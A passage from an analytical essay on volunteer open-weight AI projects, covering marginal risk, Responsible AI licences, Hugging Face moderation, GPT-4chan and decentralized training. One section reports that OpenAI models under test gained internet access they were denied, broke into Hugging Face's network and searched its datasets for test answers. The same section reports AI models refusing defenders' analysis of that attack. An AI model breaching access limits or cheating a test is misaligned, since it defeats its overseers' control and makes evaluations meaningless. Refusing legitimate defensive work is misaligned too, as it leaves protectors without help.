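Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, in March 2022. The company kept its findings private unless it decided they were worth publishing. Leahy denied that this was a change of principle, saying that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything. He conceded that releasing GPT-J, EleutherAI's six-billion-parameter model from 2021, might have been a mistake, but he still thought the decision was right, partly because safety researchers had made good use of the model.

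By June 2023 he sounded much more worried about open release. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he argued that people could not simply turn off a dangerous AI. He said hobbyists around the world were running open systems on their own hardware, so "there will be no shut-off button". He described meeting people online who wanted to use AI to hurt as many others as possible. He doubted that they could build advanced AI themselves, but thought it foolish to rely on such people not existing.

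That concern seems to conflict with EleutherAI's earlier claim that nearly all the harm would come from a few dangerous actors who would get the technology anyway. The two positions are compatible if Leahy was thinking of much stronger models in 2023, and the systems he discussed did run on GPT-4. By 2026 he was US director of the campaign group ControlAI, and in Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence* he favoured banning superintelligence. Such a ban would apply to companies that keep their weights private as well as to open projects.

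Stella Biderman, who reorganised EleutherAI as a non-profit and became its executive director, continued to defend openness. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman argued that secrecy also does harm. Google developed Minerva, a model for mathematics, in 2022, but mathematicians couldn't use it. Academics who had helped Google build a related model lost access when the project ended. EleutherAI set out to reproduce Minerva, and researchers at more than a dozen universities wrote to say they expected the result to be useful.

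Biderman also said that the filters on commercial models are "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe". If so, the public may overestimate how much safer a closed model is. But a company can improve a poor filter after an incident. Her argument is more persuasive about the value of outside scrutiny than about the risks of release.

### Marginal risk

A project doesn't need to show that its model is harmless, since almost any useful tool can do harm. It can ask about the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible:

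marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use an open model to write scam emails, and each cheats 50 people a year. A volunteer project then releases a model that writes slightly better. All the fraudsters switch to it, and each now cheats 51 people.

Harm with the release: 1,000 × 51 = 51,000 victims

Harm without it: 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 victims

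Marginal risk: 1,000 victims a year

The police could link the new model to all 51,000 victims, but its release added only 1,000. If no earlier model existed, and each fraudster writing by hand could cheat only 30 people, releasing the same model would add 21,000 victims. The project would need a much larger benefit to justify the release.

Small increases can accumulate. If every project agrees not to release a model that would raise the yearly number of victims by more than 5%, ten projects in a row could still each release one that raises it by 2%. All ten releases would stay within the limit, but the yearly total would grow from 50,000 to about 61,000, or by 22%. Projects can guard against this by also comparing each new model with the situation at a fixed date.

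It is also hard to predict what people will do with a model once they combine it with other tools. EleutherAI's history gives an example from July 2021, when OpenAI released image models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. OpenAI reportedly wrote in the documentation that it was willing to release them only because they couldn't produce anything outside ImageNet's categories. Six days later, an EleutherAI member known as RiversHaveWings combined them with CLIP, the caption-checking model that LAION also used, to make images from any written description. A developer who had tested only the original models would have greatly underestimated the marginal risk.

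### Volunteer models in late 2026

A general-purpose model that volunteers train from scratch now adds very little risk for most kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with malware or propaganda can already download a much stronger model from a company, often a Chinese one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones within months. The models already released will remain available even if the companies stop publishing new ones.

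The availability of other models also reduces the benefits of release. EleutherAI's best reason for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B was that researchers had nothing comparable, which is no longer true. Volunteer projects can still offer models whose training data outsiders can inspect, which most companies don't. This lets researchers study how particular texts influence a model's behaviour, often without needing a very capable model.

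Some volunteer models could still add more risk than their general test scores suggest. A model that is unusually fluent in a neglected language could help people defraud its speakers, even if it is poor at everything else. Volunteers who adapt a company's model also start with the abilities it already has, so their own lack of computing power no longer limits how dangerous the result can be. Further training on specialist biology might then add a lot of risk, while training on Polish novels would not.

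Biological weapons are the clearest case in which even a modest increase in risk could be unacceptable. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that openly releasing models that can help people make such weapons would cause many deaths in expectation under current conditions. It adds that better defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, could reduce the danger. The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on these defences and on which other models people can download. A weaker volunteer model would add little risk if a company had already published one with the same dangerous knowledge, but a project that improved such a model's knowledge of biology could add a lot.

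*Beyond the Binary* finds no common standard for when to release open weights, and proposes several tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. A small project could write its own rule before training begins. For each ability it is worried about, the project would name the strongest model already available to download and a test for comparing the two models. It would delay the release if its own model did better by more than a stated margin, either before or after a tester tried to train away its refusals. Someone who doesn't depend on the release for publicity or funding should decide whether the model has passed.

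## Can they limit what people do with a released model?

A project that has published its weights can still try to influence how people use them. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, or ask its host to restrict or block downloads. BigScience and BigCode relied mainly on licences, but the host, Hugging Face, has done more to stop people from getting models they might misuse.

### How the BigScience licence works

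BigScience first considered a licence allowing only non-commercial use. Jernite and colleagues explain that participants had trouble defining commercial use, and found that it often had less to do with the risk of harm than other features of a project did. For instance, someone can harass people without earning anything, and a company can sell harmless translations.

Participants therefore wrote a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which lets anyone use the model freely except for a list of forbidden uses. The licence that BigScience (2022) attached to BLOOM has three main parts:

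1. Contributors give users permission to copy, adapt and distribute the model anywhere, permanently and without payment. Companies may sell products based on it.
2. Users agree not to use the model, or anything derived from it, in 13 listed ways. They may not impersonate people, give medical advice, predict from someone's writing that they will commit a crime, or produce text without making clear that a machine wrote it.
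3. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must put the same restrictions in their own agreement with the recipient, and include a copy of the original licence.

The drafters based these restrictions on the model's documentation, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the planned EU AI Act. The restrictions also cover models that developers train on BLOOM's output to imitate it. BigScience claims no rights in the text BLOOM generates, but users may not use that text for a forbidden purpose.

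### Who could sue whom?

Suppose a researcher called Ana tunes BLOOM to chat in Portuguese and publishes the result. A company then uses Ana's model to build a phone app that interprets people's blood tests, which BLOOM's licence forbids.

| Who is bound? | Who gave them the model? | What must they do? | Who could sue them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | BigScience | Obey the restrictions and put them in the agreement with the company | BigScience |
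| The company | Ana | Obey the restrictions and put them in the app's terms | Ana, and perhaps BigScience |
| The app's users | The company | Obey the app's terms | The company, and perhaps BigScience |

Whether BigScience could enforce its restrictions against the company depends on contract and copyright law. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. BigScience's licence defines its user as anyone who uses the model for any purpose, including in an app, so BigScience could argue that the company had accepted its terms too. This would be harder to argue if Ana had left out the restrictions and the company had never seen them. BigScience could still complain about Ana, but to act against the company it would probably need to rely on copyright, which applies even to people who haven't agreed to a contract. That works only if copyright protects model weights, which is doubtful.

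It is also unclear who would sue on BigScience's behalf. The licence is an agreement with "the participants of BigScience", who never formed a legal entity. Its definition of the licensor includes anyone who may have rights in the model or who distributes it, so Hugging Face might be able to sue. Someone who relied on the app and became ill would probably have to sue under ordinary negligence or medical product law, since the licence gives injured people no claim.

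### What BigCode changed

BigCode released SantaCoder under an interim licence and StarCoder under a fuller one, the BigCode OpenRAIL-M. *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* lists the changes made in the interim licence. The most important for safety was a ban on using the model to make or spread malware. BigCode also dropped the requirement that users make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. That requirement could have helped corrections spread, but it might also have pushed users towards a version that worked less well for them.

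The final licence, which BigCode published for StarCoder, makes the legal position clearer. It describes itself as a contract as well as a copyright and patent licence, and it permits people to use the model only if they obey the restrictions. BigScience had called its copyright permission "irrevocable", a word BigCode left out. BigCode could therefore argue more easily that someone who makes malware with StarCoder has no permission to use it at all.

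BigCode also requires people to pass on information about the model. Anyone who shares StarCoder must keep its documentation, and anyone who shares an altered version must document the changes to "the same or better quality". According to BigCode's FAQ, a tuned version needs a model card, which describes a model's performance, limitations and training data, with the same sections as the original and similarly accurate information. This requirement is useful even when nobody intends harm, because developers can't act on a warning about a model's weaknesses if they never see it.

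Companies get more freedom over the wording. A company that tunes StarCoder and sells it as a coding assistant can put BigCode's restrictions in the app's terms of service, or write similar ones that serve the same purpose.

Several of the restrictions also became narrower:

| Subject | What BigScience forbids | What BigCode forbids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Giving medical advice or interpreting results | The same, if it is meant to replace professional advice |
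| Machine-written content | Failing to disclose it in any context | Failing to disclose it in public |
| Discrimination based on protected characteristics | Uses that intend it or have that effect | Uses that intend it |
| Justice, policing and immigration | Producing information for use in them | Fully automated decisions in them |

The narrower rules interfere less with legitimate work, but they also leave out some harms. If a recruitment tool unintentionally rejects more women than men, its developer has broken BLOOM's rule on discrimination. Under StarCoder's licence, the developer would be in breach only if the tool also broke the law or another restriction.

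### Are the restrictions too broad?

BigScience invited criticism of its licence in a public thread, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, which yjernite opened. The most substantial complaint came from a researcher in linguistic steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. A language model can write the text that hides the message, which could help people get around censorship. But the licence requires users to disclose that a machine wrote the text, so a censor who reads the disclosure will know which texts to check for hidden messages.

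The researcher objected that the clause was too broad, not that it was vague. A BigScience member thanked them and promised to discuss the point with colleagues. BigCode's version of the clause would allow someone to hide a message in a private email, but would require a notice if they hid one in a public post.

BigCode accepts that it is hard to word restrictions that cover real dangers without also prohibiting harmless work, and acknowledges that its own list doesn't cover every harmful use. Differences between projects' lists can also confuse users. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) compared seven licences with use restrictions and found 22 kinds of restriction. They recommend a standard core to which developers can add rules for particular fields, such as medicine.

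### Is a model with forbidden uses still open source?

Open-source software traditionally comes with the freedom to run it for any purpose, so a list of forbidden purposes contradicts the principle. BigCode agrees that StarCoder's licence is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition. (Whether such licences count as open source in EU law is a separate question.)

BigCode's defence is that the people who make a model should do what they can to prevent harm while still releasing it openly. McDuff and colleagues add that developers who can't afford custom legal agreements often have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all, whereas a ready-made RAIL lets them release it with restrictions.

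This defence is strongest for developers who would otherwise keep a model private. It applies less clearly to BLOOM and StarCoder, because BigScience and BigCode both planned an open release from early on. Without the licence, they would probably have released the models with no restrictions, so the licence is worth the inconvenience only if it changes what some users do.

### Who would pay to enforce it?

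To enforce a licence, a volunteer project would have to discover a breach, identify the person responsible and pay for a lawsuit, perhaps in another country. Community data licences such as NOODL have the same problem. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that academics and small organisations may struggle even to find out how people are using their models. Software can detect StarCoder in a program, but it can't easily detect whether someone is using that program to harass a neighbour.

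Jernite and colleagues describe a more modest purpose for the licence, which is to dissuade people from harmful uses and begin a legal framework that regulation can build on. This is a reasonable aim. A company with a legal department may well drop a product that the licence clearly forbids, especially if its customers ask about compliance. But a fraudster who has already decided to break the law is unlikely to worry about a licence.

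The 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues suggests ways to find breaches, including public complaint boards, hidden marks in a model's output and "fingerprints" that identify a model after someone has altered it. These would help a project trace its model, but somebody would still have to judge whether the use was forbidden and do something about it.

### How many models have such licences?

RAILs spread quickly at first. The share of licensed models on Hugging Face that used a RAIL grew from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024, when 41,700 models had one. Image generators were the most common type of model with a RAIL because Stable Diffusion had adopted one and many people published altered versions of it. RAILs ranked only fourth among licence types by downloads, so they were less common among the most popular models.

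By May 2025, licences that forbid certain uses covered 12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models, or roughly 78,000, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. This count isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it seems to include company licences such as those for Meta's Llama, while the earlier one counted Llama 2 separately. But including more kinds of licence should have raised the share, so it has probably fallen since 2024, even though the number of models has grown.

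BigCode kept an OpenRAIL licence for StarCoder2 in 2024. It is unclear how many other volunteer projects have followed BigScience's example. Some well-known non-volunteer developers have moved away from such licences. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. The Allen Institute for AI dropped the restrictions on its Dolma dataset, which allowed it to release its OLMo models under an ordinary open-source licence. Stable Diffusion's developers switched to an open-source licence but later returned to a RAIL.

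### Has anyone enforced one?

No developer seems to have sued a user over a forbidden use. Henderson and Lemley (2025) found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that no model's creator had sought damages or a court order to enforce its use restrictions, though some companies had suspended accounts on their own services. Volunteers who publish weights lack even that milder penalty, because they can't suspend anyone's account.

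Henderson and Lemley doubt that a lawsuit would succeed in the United States. They argue that copyright largely does not protect model weights and outputs, so it is unclear whether there is anything to license. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law may override such a claim. BigCode made its licence a contract as well, which might therefore help less in an American court than elsewhere.

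They also see advantages in leaving many of these terms unenforceable, because the terms can discourage honest research and let developers control things they don't own. They would rather legislators decide which uses of AI are harmful. A law would also apply to people who had never accepted a licence, though it would take longer to write and would differ between countries.

### Do app developers pass the restrictions on?

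Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) depend on each developer passing the use restrictions to the next, and most app developers don't appear to do so. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept that type of licence.

*Don't Trust the Label*, a later study by the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), put the figure at 4.2%. It covered only models whose developers had declared their training data, which may explain the difference. Of the 321 StarCoder applications the researchers found with a recognisable licence, 314 had dropped the model's terms. Copyleft licences survived much more often, in 39.0% of cases. Jewitt and colleagues point out that developers have software tools for copyleft, built up over decades, but nothing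 comparable for restrictions on use.

These figures don't show that 314 developers broke StarCoder's licence. The researchers found the applications by searching for code that calls the model, and such an app may contain no weights and instead fetch StarCoder from Hugging Face when someone runs it. BigCode requires people to accept the licence before downloading the model, so those users may have agreed to the restrictions directly. The studies also compared licence labels, but a developer can put the restrictions in an app's terms of service instead. Still, a business that looks only at the app's licence will usually see no sign that some uses are forbidden.

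Much of this would be easy to correct. The 2025 study tested software that recommends a compatible licence and found that it could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications. Jewitt and colleagues also recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub warn developers when an app's licence conflicts with that of a model it uses. They advise anyone who needs compliance to combine a licence with contracts or gated access.

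### What the host can do

Hugging Face controls the page from which most people download a grassroots model. With gated access, a project can require people to accept terms, as BigCode did for StarCoder, or it can review each applicant, as BigCode does for its labelled personal information. Accepting terms takes a few seconds and stops almost nobody, but it makes it harder for someone to claim later that they never agreed. Individual approval can keep a person out, but someone has to read the applications.

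Hugging Face, the host, can also disable a model under its terms of service and Content Guidelines. It disabled *EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B*, a repository whose name misspells EleutherAI. Someone could easily have mistaken it for the genuine GPT-J. The notice on the page doesn't specify which rule the uploader broke, so other developers can learn little from the case.

Hugging Face can act within hours and doesn't have to prove anything in court, so it is much more effective than a licence at stopping new downloads. However, it can't recall copies that people already have.

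### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber who later worked on OpenAssistant, tested whether Hugging Face would use these powers. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Kilcher fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from a notoriously abusive 4chan board. Bots running the model, called GPT-4chan, then wrote more than 30,000 posts on the site within 48 hours. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports that the bots produced racial slurs and antisemitic messages. Kilcher published a video about the experiment and uploaded the model to Hugging Face.

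According to The Gradient, safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner publicly alerted a member of Hugging Face's staff on 3 June. In the Hugging Face discussion thread for *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, Oakden-Rayner proposed a system like the one medical researchers use for sensitive patient data. Applicants would describe their research and sign an agreement before getting access. Applicants for one such medical dataset must also pass a course in research ethics.

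Hugging Face first removed the feature that let visitors try the model on its website. It then hurried to build a gating system, which its chief executive, Clem Delangue, announced on 7 June. The company later blocked all downloads because it could find no licence or gating that would ensure people used the model only for research. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, according to Fortune (2022). Delangue called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and wrote that Hugging Face would probably have discouraged it if Kilcher had asked first.

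Kilcher asked critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2 or GPT-J did not. This argument about marginal risk has some force, since anyone with the skill could have tuned GPT-J the same way. But Kilcher had already collected the posts and trained the model, so anyone who wanted to flood another forum with abuse could skip that work. The bots had also just shown that the model could be used to flood a forum.

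EleutherAI had no practical way to prevent any of it. If GPT-J had come with BigScience's licence, the bots would have broken the rules on harassment and undisclosed machine-written text. EleutherAI would then have had grounds for complaint, but it still couldn't have switched the bots off. Hugging Face didn't stop them either, but it prevented many more people from easily downloading the model behind them.

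### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

Relying on one host also means relying on its security. In July 2026, an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or apps on its site, and it found nothing wrong when it checked its own published software. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it had not finished assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

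Hugging Face didn't know at first who was responsible for the attack, which ran from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out during a test. The models, which included an internal prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, were not supposed to have access to the wider internet. They gained access anyway and searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI denied that the models had any malicious intent.

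The investigation also showed that restrictions on use can hinder people they aren't meant to stop. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. The steganography researcher had raised a similar problem with BLOOM's licence, that a rule against a dangerous activity can also block people trying to protect others.

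A more serious break-in could have been disastrous for grassroots projects. If an intruder had replaced StarCoder's weights with an altered version, people would have downloaded it from the genuine page with little reason to suspect anything. A project can reduce this risk with little effort by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file on a separate website, so that users can check whether their copy is the original. It could also keep a copy with a second host in case the first goes offline, but both hosts would then have to remove the model if the project wanted to withdraw it.

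## What changes when volunteers also supply the computers?

Grassroots projects have mostly relied on sponsors for computing power. Some developers now train models on machines that belong to many people and exchange results over the internet, so volunteers could in principle make a large model without a sponsor. But companies have organised most of the large runs and kept much of the control over them.

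### How to train on scattered computers

Chips in a data centre update each other several times a second, as Transformer explains in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

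A 2023 method called DiLoCo avoids the problem by letting each machine work alone for longer:

1. Every machine downloads the same model and a different portion of the training corpus.
2. Each machine trains its copy for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others.
3. It calculates how much each weight has changed, compresses the changes and uploads them.
4. Software averages everyone's changes and applies them to the shared model.
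5. Every machine updates its copy and starts the next round.

If R machines start a round with the same weights θ, and they finish with θ₁ to θ_R, then before compression the new shared weights are:

θ_new = θ − α × [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θ_R)] ÷ R

The number α sets how far the shared model moves. When α is 1, the new weights are the average of all the finished copies.

Suppose a volunteer is training a model with one billion weights. Each step takes 10 seconds, and the connection carries 60 megabits per second in each direction. At 32 bits per weight, uploading the changes takes about 9 minutes, and downloading the merged changes takes another 9.

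| When does the machine share? | Bits per weight | Training time per round | Sharing time per round | Share of time spent training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After every step | 32 | 10 seconds | 18 minutes | 1% |
| After 500 steps | 32 | 83 minutes | 18 minutes | 82% |
| After 500 steps | 4 | 83 minutes | 2 minutes | 97% |

Developers have since compressed the changes much further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe software that divides them into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each. Every change it sends takes 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position:

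(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The upload is 146 times smaller. The software records the changes it leaves out so that they can still count in later rounds. Contributors' machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds sharing.

When volunteers' machines train separately, their copies of the model diverge, which makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If the pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

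DiLoCo also requires every contributor to hold the whole model. Covenant-72B's contributors each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for data centres. The company Pluralis Research splits the model so that home computers can take part. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model divided into seven consecutive parts, with each machine holding one. The machines process text in sequence, and software compresses the data they exchange about a hundredfold.

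### Volunteers, companies and paid contributors

Volunteers showed early on that they could train a model together. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community training run that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken over three months on a standard server with eight data-centre chips.

Most of the larger runs have come from start-ups. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimated that companies in this field had raised about $145 million. One of them, Prime Intellect, announced in *INTELLECT-1 Release* that it wanted to reach the size of the leading models and ultimately build "open source AGI", meaning AI with general abilities like a person's.

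| Model | Organiser | Weights | Contributors | Who could join? | Did the organiser pay them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of 8 chips at a time | Approved contributors | Unclear |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Over 800 machines | Unclear | Unclear |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | Unclear | Approved contributors | Unclear |
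| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | At least 70 over the whole run | Anyone with enough chips | Yes, in cryptocurrency |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | Anyone with a suitable machine | Unclear |
| Crowd-v1 (2026) | CrowdGPT | 658 million | Unclear | Members of the public | No sign of payment |

Nous Research trains Consilience through its Psyche network. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by adapting an existing model, QwQ-32B. Contributors generated worked answers to problems, which the company used to improve the model's reasoning. For INTELLECT-3, the company went back to a central cluster.

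Covenant-72B is hard to call a volunteer project because its contributors used very expensive equipment and earned tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI-related work. Pluralis-8B is closer to a volunteer project, at least in the equipment people used. Epoch AI also mentions that Pluralis had earlier trained a model with 7.5 billion weights through a volunteer network.

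CrowdGPT fits the description of a grassroots project best. It asks people to contribute their own computers to a shared model, which it plans to keep open. The documentation, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, describes the model before any training, when its weights were still random. Crowd-v1 is less than half the size of GPT-2, so even a successful run would produce a very weak model by current standards. (The documentation also gives a figure of 502 million weights, but the listed dimensions work out at 658 million.)

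### Who chooses the data?

Contributing a computer doesn't give volunteers a say in the training corpus. Covenant AI divided up an existing collection of web text called DCLM and assigned portions to contributors. Pluralis used another, FineWeb-Edu. Nous Research combined web text with BigCode's The Stack v2, so BigCode's decisions about licences and opt-outs also affect Consilience. CrowdGPT's documentation doesn't name a training corpus.

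Central control of the data helps safety because the organiser can filter the data before anyone starts training. A project could use EleutherAI's biology filter just as it would in a data centre. But Covenant-72B's contributors downloaded their portions of the corpus in advance. If a filter misses illegal or private material, this method puts copies of it on many people's machines.

### Who can stop a run?

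Pluralis could have stopped its own training run, which Avraham and colleagues acknowledge "was not decentralized". The company ran the gatekeeper program that admitted each machine, and only its own machines averaged the weights, so the contributors could hardly have continued without those machines.

Authority over Covenant-72B is harder to determine because the run depended on Bittensor's payments. On 9 April 2026, about a month after reporting its results, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of holding authority over a network that was supposed to have no one in charge, and of suspending its token payments. Steeves denied that he could suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant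 AI exit* (2026).

If Covenant AI is right, one person could have ended a run by cutting off the contributors' income, but if Steeves is right, it is less clear who could have stopped the payments in an emergency. Bittensor's token lost 15% of its value after the announcement, and a larger fall could drive contributors away even if nobody decided to stop the run.

Kryś and colleagues worry about networks that coordinate themselves entirely, because a government would have no obvious person to hold responsible and no central machine to turn off. They noted in July 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised.

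### Contributors already have the model

When a project ends a run, the people training the model still have it. With DiLoCo, every contributor has an up-to-date copy after each round. If Covenant AI had found an alarming result in its final tests, it could have declined to publish the model, but any contributor could have published it.

A project that gives volunteers copies of the model to train effectively decides on release when it lets them join. To be able to withhold a dangerous model, it has to test during training and stop while contributors have only a weaker version. Covenant AI had no plan to withhold its weights, and published the intermediate versions as well as the finished one.

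Splitting the model helps keep any one contributor from copying all of it, since a Pluralis contributor held only one of the seven parts. People with different parts could still combine them, and Pluralis is working on a method to prevent anyone from extracting usable weights. That would let a community keep control of its model and perhaps switch it off. But outsiders couldn't download and study the model, so the project would lose one of the main benefits that EleutherAI and BigScience claimed for open release.

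Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has all the weights. This seems doubtful for Pluralis itself, whose machines regularly saved copies of the model's parts to cloud storage, so the company could presumably have assembled the full set of weights.

### How organisers detect bad contributions

Paying people for their work gives them a reason to fake it. Covenant AI therefore used a system called Gauntlet to score contributions before merging them:

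1. It checks that each contributor is active and that their copy matches the shared model.
2. For a sample of contributors, it applies the submitted changes and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small amount of text.
3. It repeats the test on text from the contributor's assigned portion and on other text. If the changes help more with the other text, the contributor gets a negative score, because they may have copied someone else's work.
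4. It combines these scores with past results and selects up to 20 contributors for the round.
5. It rescales their changes so that one person's unusually large ones can't dominate the average.

On average, 24.4 contributors submitted changes in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9. The limit of 20 excluded some acceptable work, so the three in ten submissions left out were not all faulty or dishonest.

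Gauntlet is a sensible defence against laziness and against sabotage that makes the model worse. It offers less protection against a contributor who wants to add a hidden harmful behaviour, because their changes could pass all five steps if they also improve the model's predictions of ordinary text.

Pluralis relied more on controlling the software. Its gatekeeper checked that contributors were running the genuine program, which shut itself down if it produced invalid numbers or failed two of the last three rounds of averaging. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, so the system had to handle a lot of ordinary unreliability.

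Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose who could take part in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Requiring approval can keep out strangers with bad intentions, but it reduces the openness that makes volunteer computing attractive.

CrowdGPT publishes a cryptographic hash of its starting file, and anyone can regenerate the file from a published recipe to check it. This protects only the initial random weights. CrowdGPT's documentation doesn't explain how the project will check the changes volunteers make.

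### Did anyone publish a safety policy?

CrowdGPT's documentation contains no safety policy. It warns people not to use Crowd-v1 as a chatbot, but only because the model hasn't learned anything yet. It is unclear whether Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI or Pluralis set any safety rule for these runs, such as stopping if a test gave a certain result.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B and its chat version with other models on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. None of those benchmarks measures how often a model helps with dangerous requests. Covenant AI released both versions under an Apache licence, which doesn't list forbidden uses, and CrowdGPT chose the similarly permissive MIT licence. The Decentralization Research Center found that most alternatives to concentrated AI are left out of the safety debate, which concerns a few leading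 systems. These projects seem to be among those left out.

### How large could these runs become?

Developers measure the scale of training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and by six:

Covenant-72B: 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Pluralis-8B: 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

The run on mostly consumer chips was therefore about one-nineteenth the size of the one on data-centre chips.

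Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about one-thousandth as much computing as the leading companies' models. The computing used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate, it would close in about five years (Epoch AI estimates five and a half).

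Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, because someone has to supply the machines. It estimates a ceiling from two earlier networks. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak, roughly 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and similar to that used for GPT-4. Bitcoin's network cost about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI equipment could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a leading model in 2025.

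Folding@home is the better guide to unpaid computing, since people run Bitcoin machines to make money. Pluralis's results suggest how many volunteers a run on the scale of Folding@home would need:

330 machines × (2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2.6 × 10²²) ≈ 254,000 machines

That estimate is close to the 280,000 graphics chips that Kryś and colleagues say Folding@home had at its peak. The real number would probably be higher than the estimate, because Pluralis supplied some machines itself and larger networks are less efficient. Volunteers might also be less eager to help a chatbot project than to help medical research.

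### Would they escape rules built on large data centres?

Governments can find a large data centre fairly easily, and some laws apply only to models trained above a certain scale. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a well-funded developer could use smaller, scattered sites to exceed every existing or proposed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster as one response, but warns that this would make monitoring harder and more intrusive. A limit low enough to catch gaming computers would affect a very large number of households.

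The developer Rahman describes is trying to hide, but a volunteer project has to recruit in public. Pluralis even published a live dashboard of its training run. A government would have little trouble finding such a project, but stopping it would be harder if thousands of people in different countries could carry on without the organiser.

The other view is that these models are too far behind to matter, and the results so far support it. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, about the same as random guessing. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any useful method that smaller groups invent and run it on more chips.

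This second view is currently more convincing for models trained from scratch, but it is weaker for projects that adapt an existing model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues note that this later stage of training suits scattered machines particularly well. They add that training over the internet could become a more important source of open models if companies stop publishing their weights. A volunteer model that poses almost no marginal risk today could then pose much more, even if it were still well behind the best private models.

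## Which legal duties fall on a project with no company behind it?

The strictest AI laws in Europe and the United States apply only to models trained with far more computing power than any volunteer project is known to have used. The EU's AI Act also sets lighter duties for smaller models. These can apply to a project even if it gives its model away and has no office in Europe.

### Who counts as the provider?

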